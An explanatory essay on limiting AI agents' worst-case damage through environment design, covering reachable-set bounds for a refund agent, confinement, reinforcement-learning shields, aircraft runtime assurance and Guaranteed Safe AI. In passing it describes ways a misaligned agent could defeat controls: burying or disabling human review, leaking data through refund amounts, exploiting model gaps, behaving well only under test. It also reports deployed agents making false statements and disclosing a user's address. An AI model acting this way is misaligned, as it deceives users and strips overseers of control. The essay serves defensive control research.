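# Designing environments that limit the worst an AI agent can do

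## What it means to bound the worst an agent can do

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It takes an action, such as reading a file or making a payment, then uses the result to choose the next one. Most work on making agents safe concerns the model. Developers train it to pursue what its operators intend, then test whether it does. Another approach starts from the agent's environment, which is everything the agent can observe and change, including its tools, accounts, network connection and the people who act on its output. If the environment allows only certain actions, and those actions can lead only to certain outcomes, then no agent can cause anything worse there than the worst of those outcomes, even if it is trying to do harm.

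This approach is appealing because operators would not need to know the model's real goals. A misaligned agent, one that pursues something other than what its operators intend, may be hard to tell from a well-behaved one until it does damage, but the same limits apply to both. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether such limits hold against a capable agent, whether people can repair the harm that gets through, whether many small permitted harms add up to a large one, and how much useful work the limits prevent. These disputes are easier to follow with an exact definition of "the worst".

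### A refund agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, an essay on controlling agents from the outside, Brooker uses the example of an agent that issues refunds. Brooker works on such controls at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. To add numbers to the example, suppose the agent works for a shop with 2,000 open orders.

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, in as much detail as matters. Here it records whether each of the 2,000 orders has been refunded and for how much. An action is something the agent can do, such as refunding $35 on order 1,172. A transition is the resulting change in state, in this case order 1,172 going from "not refunded" to "refunded, $35". A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In a present-day agent, the policy is roughly the model together with its instructions. One policy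 might refund only customers who have returned their goods, while another might refund those who complain the most.

Here, a permitted action is one that the environment will carry out. If the agent's instructions include "never refund an order twice" but the payment system would process a second refund, then the second refund is permitted. The instruction may well change the agent's behavior, but the agent could still issue the second refund.

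### The reachable set and the bound

Start from the state in which no order has had a refund. Add every state that one permitted action can produce from there, then every state that one further action can produce from any of those, and carry on until nothing new turns up. The resulting collection, *R*, is the reachable set: every state that some sequence of permitted actions can bring about. Let *D*(*s*) be the damage in state *s*, on whatever scale the designer has chosen. The worst-case bound *B* is the largest damage anywhere in the set:

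*B* = max *D*(*s*), taken over all states *s* in *R*

For the refund agent, let *D*(*s*) be the total the shop has paid out in refunds. This overstates the damage, since some refunds will be deserved, but that is harmless in an upper limit. Each refund must be under $500, and each order can have only one. An order can therefore have no refund or one of any amount from one cent to $499.99, which makes 50,000 possibilities. With 2,000 orders, the reachable set has 50,000 to the power of 2,000 members, a number more than nine thousand digits long.

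There are too many of those states to list, but the designer can bound total refunds without listing them. In every state, each order has added at most $499.99 to the total, so the total is at most 2,000 × $499.99 = $999,980 and cannot reach $1,000,000. Practical bounds often work this way. The designer finds a property that is true at the start and that no permitted action can break, so it holds in every reachable state, however many there are.

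That calculation doesn't depend on the agent's aims. A policy can only choose among the permitted actions. The first state it encounters is in *R*, and if the present state is in *R*, so is the next one, because *R* contains everything that a permitted action can produce from there. Every state that any policy visits therefore lies in *R*, with damage of at most *B*. This is true of a policy that makes honest mistakes, one that picks actions at random, and one that a fraudster has hijacked by hiding instructions in an email, which is known as prompt injection. With refund rules like these, as Brooker puts it, a shop can work out its exposure without worrying about "the prompt injection attack of the week". The argument requires that the agent cannot rewrite the rules, which is why Brooker wants them in a layer outside the agent.

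Testing can estimate an agent's expected damage. Suppose testers run the agent on a large sample of past conversations and find that it wrongly refunds 3 orders in 100, at an average of $40. Its expected damage over 2,000 orders is 2,000 × 0.03 × $40, or $2,400. In general, a policy's expected damage is the sum over all states *s* of *D*(*s*) times the probability that the policy ends in *s*. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no policy's expected damage can exceed *B*, and in this example it is about 1/400 of *B*.

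Which figure a shop should care about depends on what it fears. The $2,400 figure describes one policy dealing with one mix of customers. It stops being valid when the developer updates the model or fraudsters learn the agent's habits, and it was never valid if the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test. The $999,980 figure still holds in all these cases. But it doesn't measure how likely that loss is, and a shop that set aside a million dollars to cover losses from its refund agent would probably be wasting its money.

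*B* is even more pessimistic when the environment involves chance. If the payment processor has a fault that sends a refund twice once in ten million payments, then a state in which all 2,000 refunds were sent twice is reachable. *B* therefore doubles, even though no policy could make that state at all likely. A designer who finds this too pessimistic can instead compute the largest expected damage over all policies, which still covers every aim the agent might have but weights accidents by their probability. With a reliable payment processor, the two figures are equal, because a policy that refunds $499.99 on every order is certain to cause damage of *B*.

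Machine learning also has an older use of worst cases that is easy to confuse with this one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of practical research problems, describes methods that train a learner to optimise its worst-case performance, or to keep the probability of very bad performance small, rather than to maximise its expected reward. Those methods shape the policy, whereas *B* is a property of the environment and stays the same if someone replaces the policy.

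### What an agent has done and what it could do

An operator may watch the refund agent for a year and never see it pay more than $80, but that does not shrink the agent's reachable set. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a formal treatment of institutions run by AI, likewise defines reach as whatever a system could do within a set number of steps, whether or not it has ever done it. The step limit is useful in practice. If an employee reviews the refund account after every 100 actions and can stop the agent, refunds between reviews cannot exceed 100 × $499.99, or $49,999.

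Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, measured what a designer can miss by working from a list of known dangers instead of tracing the paths that exist. Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application. The application's previous check, a list of forbidden strings, caught two of them, while a check that traced every route through the program's internal calls caught all eight. Removing a coding agent's tools by name also left gaps. With every tool named for a particular effect removed, the agent could still produce 5 of 10 kinds of effect because it still had a shell, which runs any command the agent types. These tests are small, but the mechanism is general, since one broad tool can restore all the capabilities that a designer removed by name.

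The reachable set cannot always be computed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in operating systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every computer system in which permitted actions can change who has permission to do what, whether a given user or program could ever acquire a given right. Algorithms do exist for restricted kinds of system. The refund agent is an easy case because its list of actions is short and fixed, and a designer who wants a bound has good reason to keep it that way.

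### Three things a designer can restrict

The most direct way to limit an agent is to restrict the actions it is offered. A designer can leave a tool out or narrow what it accepts. The $500 limit does the latter, and the rule Brooker gives for it essentially requires the amount in the request to be less than 500. A tool gateway, a checkpoint that all of the agent's requests must pass through, can apply such a rule without a record of what the agent did earlier.

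Actions that look harmless alone can cause harm in combination. Suppose the shop gives its agent another tool, which opens new orders free of charge so that the agent can send replacements. Opening an order pays out no money, but each new order can be refunded for up to $499.99 and the agent can open as many as it likes, so the bound of $999,980 no longer holds. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such combinations. It also describes a variant in which an agent has no access to sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access.

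The designer can also restrict which states the agent can reach, by allowing an action except when it would lead to a bad state. In the research literature, a shield is a component that does this for any state the designer has marked as forbidden. "One refund per order" is a rule that restricts states this way, since it blocks a second refund even when the request is identical to the first. This rule matters more than the $500 limit, because without it an agent could refund $499.99 on a single order ten thousand times and pay out $4,999,900 while keeping every payment within the limit.

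Such a rule needs a record of earlier actions, and the bound is only as reliable as that record. Cedar, the language of Brooker's printed rule, evaluates each request by itself, but AWS has since released an extension called Dogwood whose rules can refer to earlier actions. According to AWS's documentation, *Temporal policies*, that history covers only the current session and goes back at most 24 hours. If the shop enforced its one-refund rule only through Dogwood, an agent could pay out $999,980 in one session and the same again in the next. The shop can close that gap by recording each refund on the order in its ledger.

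A rule that tracks an agent's past actions can also fail because of timing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent submits three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a rule that caps the total at $5,000. If the rule counts only completed transfers, all three go through because none has completed yet. Counting requests instead blocks the third. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate work to one another, avoids the problem by deducting from an agent's budget before each action runs. It defines an agent's maximal blast radius, the security term for the most damage the agent could do with its present access, from the resources within its scope and its remaining budget.

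The last of the three restrictions is on effects that nobody can undo. Suppose each refund waits 48 hours before the money leaves, and staff can cancel it in the meantime. The agent has the same actions as before and can still put all 2,000 orders into the state "refund pending". But the damage *D*(*s*) should now count only the loss that would remain after the staff made the best repair they could, so it includes settled refunds in full and leaves out pending ones. If the staff check the list every day and cancel the bad refunds, the bound falls close to zero, though refunds take longer.

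That is often a good trade, but the low figure holds only if the staff check on time, recognise a bad refund, and keep the power to cancel it. An agent that could disable the cancel button, or bury the list under thousands of plausible entries, could bring back the old figure. A trap is a state from which neither the agent nor its operators can return to a good one, and delays are worth having only where they keep the agent out of traps.

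### What the refund bound leaves out

If the agent can also write to customers, as nearly every customer-service agent can, the reachable set includes a state in which it has told all 2,000 customers something false and refunded nobody. In that state *D*(*s*) is zero, because *D* counts only refunds. The bound of $999,980 is still correct, even though the shop may be in serious trouble.

An agent can cost its owner money just by producing text, even without a refund tool. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Moffatt relied on this, but the airline had no such policy. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable and ordered it to pay a modest sum, rejecting its argument that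 the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Smaller cases of this kind are common. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a toilet paper company that emailed a customer a subscription price more than doubled by a typing error. When the customer queried it, the company's agent confirmed the wrong price, and the company shut the agent down. Mitchell also reports that Meta's support agent invented a case number for a complaint it had never filed. A limit on payments would not have prevented either false statement.

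A limit on money also doesn't prevent disclosure. In September 2026, a seller on Facebook Marketplace said that Meta's agent, Muse, had agreed to a very low price and sent the buyer to his building. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's reply that Muse usually asks for permission. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) adds that the agent arranged the pickup without the seller's knowledge. A minimum price would have prevented the bad bargain but not the disclosure of his address, which he cannot take back.

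So the usefulness of a bound depends very much on the choice of *D*, and a convenient measure may be a poor one. Amodei and colleagues give the example of empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures, roughly, how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can choose between. An agent that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million houses.

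A designer can add more to *D*. Leaked records are fairly easy to add. If the agent can look up every customer and write freely to anyone, the worst case is that all 2,000 records get out, and letting the agent look up fewer customers lowers that number. False promises are harder to add, because the harm from each one depends on what the customer does next and how a court treats it. The customer and the court are also part of the environment, and the shop has no list of their permitted actions. Brooker acknowledges that his essay is about what agents can do and only touches on what they can say.

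### Confinement and bounded exploration

People tried to limit programs without trusting them long before there were AI agents. An early paper on the problem, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), was about leaks. It imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. If it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted to "confine an arbitrary program", meaning that no confined program could leak, whatever its author intended, though some programs might no longer work. The customer imposes confinement when the program runs and needs no evidence about the program's character, so confinement, like *B*, does not depend on aims.

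Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical. Anything less requires finding and blocking every channel through which information might escape, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all. One channel on his list was the customer's bill. The owner of the service has to receive a copy, so the service can encode the customer's data in the amount. By restricting the form of the bill, the customer can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though not easily to zero. Lampson suggested that where blocking a channel completely is too burdensome, the customer might accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

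The refund agent can also leak information through the amounts it refunds, even with its messages switched off. Each order has 50,000 possible outcomes, so it can carry about 15.6 bits. An accomplice who had placed ten orders could receive about 156 bits by reading the amounts, enough for two sixteen-digit card numbers. If the shop permits only refunds of the exact purchase price, each order can carry just one bit, refunded or not, and the accomplice gets ten bits in total, although the sequence and timing of the payments could carry a little more.

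The idea reached machine learning through the problem of exploration. A learning system has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, and in the physical world some of those will wreck the machine. One remedy Amodei and colleagues list is bounded exploration. If the designers know that part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action within it is recoverable or limited in harm, they can let the learner explore freely there. Their example is a quadcopter flying high above the ground, where a person or another program has ample time to rescue it from any mistake. If the designers also have a model of how the machine moves, they can check before each action whether it would take the learner out of the safe region.

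Lampson was guarding against a program that might be working for somebody else, whereas Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, and their quadcopter does not resist rescue. The guarantee extends to a misaligned policy only if that policy cannot use the time available for rescue to obstruct the rescuer. It also requires designers to know which states are safe. For a robot helicopter, they can write a rule by hand, such as one that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. For an agent that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could anticipate every failure, so the safe region would have to come from a more systematic method.

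## The view that dangerous states can be computed and ruled out

Amodei and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to find the safe region than hand-written rules. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines, offers one. A designer writes down which states are forbidden and what each action can lead to. An algorithm then computes every state from which the agent can still be sure of avoiding the forbidden ones, and a guard blocks any action that might take the agent out of that region.

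This approach is attractive because a proof covers cases nobody thought of and, like the refund agent's bound, holds for every policy. Unlike most hand-written rules, the algorithm also blocks nothing that it could safely permit. These advantages depend on the designer's description of the environment being accurate, and most of the disagreement is about whether anyone could write such a description for the settings in which capable AI agents work.

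### A safety game in a corridor

Computer scientists treat the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent. On each turn the agent picks an action, and the opponent picks which of that action's possible outcomes occurs. The agent wins if play never reaches a forbidden state. Letting an opponent choose the outcomes covers every kind of bad luck, without assuming that the environment is malicious. The agent's winning region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the opponent does.

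The algorithm finds this region by elimination. It starts with all the states that are not forbidden, then removes each state in which no action keeps every possible outcome inside the set. Those removals may leave other states without a safe action, so it makes another pass, and it stops when a pass removes nothing. In symbols, let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that action *a* might lead to from state *s*:

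*W*₀ = all states that are not forbidden

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states *s* in *W*ₖ for which at least one action *a* has Post(*s*, *a*) entirely inside *W*ₖ

The process must end if there are finitely many states, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. The shield permits an action *a* in state *s* only if Post(*s*, *a*) lies entirely inside the final set, *W*.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cell 5 is a pit. Cell 4 is icy, so the agent may slide into the pit whatever action it takes there. "Walk" moves the agent one cell forward, "run" moves it one or two, and "back" moves it one cell back. Cell 1 has a wall behind it, so "back" has no effect there.

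The set starts as cells 1 to 4. On the first pass cell 4 drops out, since every action there might lead to the pit. Cell 3 stays, because "back" leads to cell 2. Cells 1 and 2 also have safe actions. On the next pass the algorithm checks cells 1 to 3 again, now with cell 4 outside the set. Each of them still has "back", so nothing more drops out and the winning region is cells 1, 2 and 3. The shield then permits the following:

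| Cell | Walk | Run | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted (to 2) | Permitted (to 2 or 3) | Permitted (stays in 1) |
| 2 | Permitted (to 3) | Blocked (might reach 4) | Permitted (to 1) |
| 3 | Blocked (to 4) | Blocked (to 4 or 5) | Permitted (to 2) |

An agent that starts in one of these cells stays within them whatever its policy, so its reachable set is cells 1 to 3. If *D* counts only falls into the pit as damage, the worst-case bound *B* is zero. Here the designer names the outcome to avoid and the algorithm derives the rules, whereas the designer of the refund agent chose the rules and then worked out what they would allow.

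A guard that checked only one step ahead would do much worse. It would block actions that might land the agent in cell 5 and permit everything else, including the move from cell 3 to cell 4, which is harmless in itself. Once the agent was on the ice, no safe action would remain.

The shield can also block useful tasks. Suppose the agent's task is to fetch a parcel from cell 4. The shield makes this impossible, and a better design would not help, because any shield that lets the agent onto the ice gives up the guarantee. If the ice caused a slide only once in a thousand visits, and the parcel held urgent medicine, many operators would accept the risk. This kind of shield does not let them, because it treats an unlikely slide the same as a certain one.

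### Shields for learning agents

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They show why a guard must plan ahead with the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything looks wrong. The consequences of the rules are harder to see in another of their examples, a water tank.

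The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm built a game with 602 states from these rules and used it to derive a shield with two thresholds that the rules don't state. The shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, adds 6 litres and could fill a tank that was at 94. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could let the tank drain completely before the valve was allowed to open again.

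A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, so in cell 2 of the corridor it would offer only "walk" and "back". A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the agent chose "run" in cell 3, the shield would send it back to cell 2 instead. A post-posed shield works even with a policy that nobody can retrain, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But it requires a sensible substitute action. Braking may work for a car, and refusing the request may work for a payment, but some situations have no obvious substitute.

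The 2017 experiments used small simulations. In two grid mazes, one with bombs and one with a moving opponent, only the unshielded robots earned negative rewards, which came from breaking safety rules. A simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners reached equally good policies, but the shielded ones reached them much sooner. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield stopped the agent from running out of oxygen without affecting its score.

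Shields reduced these agents' performance little or not at all, and often improved it. That is encouraging, though in these tasks an agent could evidently score well without taking forbidden risks, unlike the agent sent to fetch a parcel from the ice. The results also depended on how the shield was designed. In the maze with the moving opponent, only one shielded version found the best path. In that version, the agent ranked three actions, the shield took the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the unsafe ones. The *Seaquest* shield also had the advantage of reading the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, which would not be possible on a real submarine.

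Later work found that an operator cannot safely remove the shield once the agent has learned its task. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Shields improved performance during training in every case, but in most experiments the final policies of shielded agents produced more unsafe behaviour than those of agents trained without a shield. An agent that never experiences a crash has little reason to learn to avoid one. Penalising agents for blocked actions didn't solve the problem. A shield changes the agent's environment and may leave its policy no safer, or even less safe.

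The larger obstacle has been the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. An environment as large as the refund agent's is far too big to search exhaustively, but the designer can often leave most features out. The simulated car moved around an area of 480 by 480 pixels, but its shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels, and the algorithm built the shield in two seconds. Similarly, a rule of one refund per order requires only one bit for each order, and the designer can treat the orders separately.

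Where that isn't enough, the shield can do its calculations while the agent is running and look only a fixed number of steps ahead, as Könighofer and colleagues did for *Snake*. This greatly reduces the computation, but the agent may still reach a state where every action is dangerous if that state lies just beyond the horizon, as it could with a one-step guard in the corridor. The calculation also isn't guaranteed to finish before the agent has to act, so the method suits only settings where waiting is safe.

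The tools have improved since. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released software that builds shields within the programming tools most researchers in the field already use. In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent eventually did reasonably well at the task but kept falling in. In another test, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid a pursuer, while the shielded one soon reached its goal. The software still handles only small state spaces. It automatically models the grid worlds supplied with it, but a person has to write the model for any other environment, which Pranger and Könighofer call "a formidable challenge".

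One way around that is to build the shield's model from the agent's own experience. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) did this in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* and found far fewer undesired events during training. They could not rule such events out, because the agent may have to have an accident before the model includes it. Their shield also deliberately permits actions the agent has never tried, so that it can explore. The method is useful for a robot that can withstand a few bumps, but it gives no worst-case bound.

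### Shields that allow some risk

In many environments every action has some chance of disaster, and the elimination procedure removes every state. A designer who still wants a guarantee has to say how much risk is acceptable. It is tempting to set a limit for each step, say 0.1%, and block any action above it. But the risk accumulates. If every step carries a 0.1% chance of disaster whatever happened before, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is

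1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. To keep the total at 1% over 1,000 steps, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.001%, which might rule out nearly everything the agent could do.

The operator presumably cares about the total risk of an agent's actions, but earlier probabilistic shields assessed each action separately, by comparing its risk with that of the safest action available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield can allow every action in a sequence whose combined risk is over the limit. They also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes.)

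The proof uses a tiny environment in which a coin toss sends the agent to a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the operator will accept a total risk of death of up to 50%. A policy of taking the fatal door only in the left room is acceptable, since the agent dies half the time, and so is a policy of taking it only in the right room. Under a policy of taking it in both rooms, the agent always dies.

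Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent reaches for the fatal door. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe because it never happened. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it permits the door, it must block the fatal door on the right, which interferes with a different acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues showed that for any limit above zero and below one, there is an environment like this in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with an acceptable one. The classical shield can do this when the limit is exactly zero.

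The theorem doesn't rule out useful probabilistic shields. A designer can decide in advance to permit the fatal door on the left and never on the right. That is safe, and no safe shield could permit more, but the decision is arbitrary. Heck and colleagues built shields that base such decisions on an agent's past choices and add a permission only after checking that the total risk stays within the limit. These shields must keep track of what the agent has done in the current run. They can learn new permissions between runs but not during one, because a shield that changes after every step can let an unsafe policy through even if each version is safe.

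They tested the shields on several tasks, including a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that ignored safety had a 12.5% chance of ending up in the pit. The classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. The new shield that learns between runs allowed about 20% of choices when the risk was limited to 10%, and 94% when the limit was 20%. Accepting some risk can therefore give the agent much more freedom, but how much depends heavily on the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, an agent with a shield of the older kind had about a 48% chance of reaching the bad state, the same as with no shield. The new shield kept that chance to 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices.

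Even the slowest of the new shields handled about 700 choices a second, which is fast enough for an agent that makes a few tool calls a minute. The size of the environments is more limiting, since the largest had about 87,000 states. The method also assumes that the designer knows every probability in the environment exactly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that probabilities are known exactly. Their shield has a range for each probability and calculates risk from the worst value in the range. It also keeps a budget, which is the total chance of disaster that the agent may still run. Suppose an action leads to a dangerous state with a probability between 5% and 10%, and even the best play from there ends in disaster 40% of the time. The worst-case risk is 10% × 40%, or 4%, so the shield allows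 the action if the agent has 5% left in its budget but not if it has 3%. A shield that used a best guess of 7% would calculate a risk of 2.8% and allow the action in both cases.

The ranges come from experiments. If an action never leads to the pit in 1,000 trials, the best estimate of the probability is zero, but the true probability could be higher. For that one outcome, the statistical method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence range with an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%. More trials narrow the range. The researchers proved that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that the shield permits stays within the risk limit. They also proved that, under some further conditions, an agent using the shield can still earn almost all the reward that a safe policy could.

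In their experiments, which included versions of the game *Pacman*, the shields met the safety threshold throughout. With few trials, the agents earned less than they could have, and in one version of *Pacman* the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. As the number of trials grew, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields relied on best guesses often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when data was scarce. Each measurement of safety used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a very low risk, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof.

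The proof by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assumes either that the designer already knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. This condition matters a great deal for rare disasters, because no number of trials can show that something which has never happened is impossible. Either assumption is easy to check in a video game. For an agent with access to a company's network, the designer would have to make assumptions about the possible outcomes, and these are what the designer most needs to find out.

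### Backup controllers in aircraft

Aircraft engineers have long faced a similar problem. They may want to use a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify, in an environment too complicated for anyone to compute every safe state. Their solution, known as runtime assurance, requires them only to verify a simple backup controller and work out the states from which it can keep the aircraft safe. The untrusted controller flies the aircraft until its next action would take it outside those states, and then the backup takes over. In a design called the Simplex architecture, separate switching logic controls when this happens.

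In the corridor, the backup controller could be the rule "always go back", which is safe when the agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 3. If the agent chose "run" in cell 2, this backup would send it to cell 1, while a preemptive shield would still have let it walk to cell 3. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield leaves the agent free to choose any safe action, while a backup controller imposes its own. The advantage of the backup is that engineers have to analyse only one way of staying safe.

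The best-known system of this general kind is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When it is almost too late for this manoeuvre to avoid the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system waits this long because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would not tolerate frequent interruptions.

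That is better evidence than any grid world can provide, because real aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. But pilots can override the system. The designers could assume that pilots do not want to crash, whereas a misaligned agent with the same override would use it.

Learned policies have flown under a similar arrangement. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI agents trained with machine learning began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. If an experimental controller exceeds set limits, the X-62A can disengage it and return to its ordinary flight controls. Safety pilots were also on board, and DARPA reported that they did not have to take over during the dogfights. The programme made 21 test flights in about its first ten months. The flights show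 that a learned policy can do demanding work inside such limits, but none of these policies was trying to get around them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Aircraft and water tanks have a few well-understood ways to fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the same kind of assurance to AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

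*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes three components, each with a counterpart in the corridor. A world model describes what each action can lead to, like the map of the cells. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, like the rule against entering cell 5. A verifier checks that the AI system's output meets the specification according to the model, like the elimination procedure. The AI system never acts on the world directly, because everything it produces must pass the verifier first.

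This would not require anyone to understand the AI system. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, agreed in a comment on Ammann's post that verifying a large modern neural network from the inside isn't likely to be practical. He would have the system produce a proof along with each solution. A "gatekeeper", a program between the AI and the world, would check the proof and let the solution through only if the proof holds. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is simple and takes little computation. An untrusted AI can therefore find the proofs while people rely only on a small checker. As AI gets better at mathematics, it can prove more, so this method becomes more powerful through the same progress that makes agents more dangerous.

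The main attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

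Dalrymple, then the programme's director, later cancelled a competition for teams to build specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without the programme's help. He also thought it more likely than not that no team would have been selected. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, according to its home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

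His successor, Ammann, sets out the programme's new direction in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The programme has moved £18 million from the cancelled work to open-source tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

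One reason to start there is that formal methods have already worked on software. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a pilot. One of these components was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Such proofs were difficult because they took so much labour, which AI may now reduce. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections that power grids and water systems use.

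A formally verified firewall or operating system would help an operator confine an agent, since the agent could not exploit a bug that the proof rules out. But the programme's first target is narrower than its original goal, because a proof about the software around an agent does not show what the agent can do to the world through the connections the software permits.

### A guarantee about a model

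The main objection to this approach is that its guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Suppose the designer's map of the corridor is wrong and cell 3 is icy too, so that any action there may slide the agent into cell 4. The shield still permits a walk from cell 2 to cell 3, so the agent can end up in the pit even though every step of the calculation is correct.

The mathematics of shields makes explicit that the guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment ever does something the model excludes, the game moves to a "paradise state", from which the agent's side always wins. This counts as a win because the guarantee doesn't cover behavior outside the model. A capable misaligned agent could deliberately search for such gaps, which a clumsy agent would find only by accident.

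Ammann accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but replies that a model only needs to be a sound overapproximation, one that includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that could not. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 20, although it is far from exact. The corridor model already treats "run" this way, allowing for one cell or two without predicting which.

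A designer who is unsure about cell 3 can do the same by assuming that it might be icy. The elimination procedure then removes cell 4 and then cell 3. Cells 1 and 2 remain, with "walk" and "back" permitted in cell 1 and only "back" in cell 2. This shield is safe whether or not cell 3 is icy. But if the designer is unsure about every cell and assumes that any of them might be icy, the procedure removes them all, and the shield permits no actions even though the model is still sound.

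So Ammann's reply is right in principle, and the dispute is over whether a model cautious enough to be true would let an agent do anything useful. One critic who replied to Ammann's post, and who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted and been offered co-authorship, called the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". He complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method can work, and about powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify formally that an AI must not exploit it.

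Defenders have partly answered this objection by reducing what the model must cover. For a machine that synthesises DNA, Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of approved sequences, and the gatekeeper would make sure that the machine produced nothing else. Checking a sequence against the list is much more feasible than calculating whether it is dangerous to people, because it requires no model of human biology. But safety then depends on the board's judgement, and the agent cannot make any new sequence, however useful, until the board approves it.

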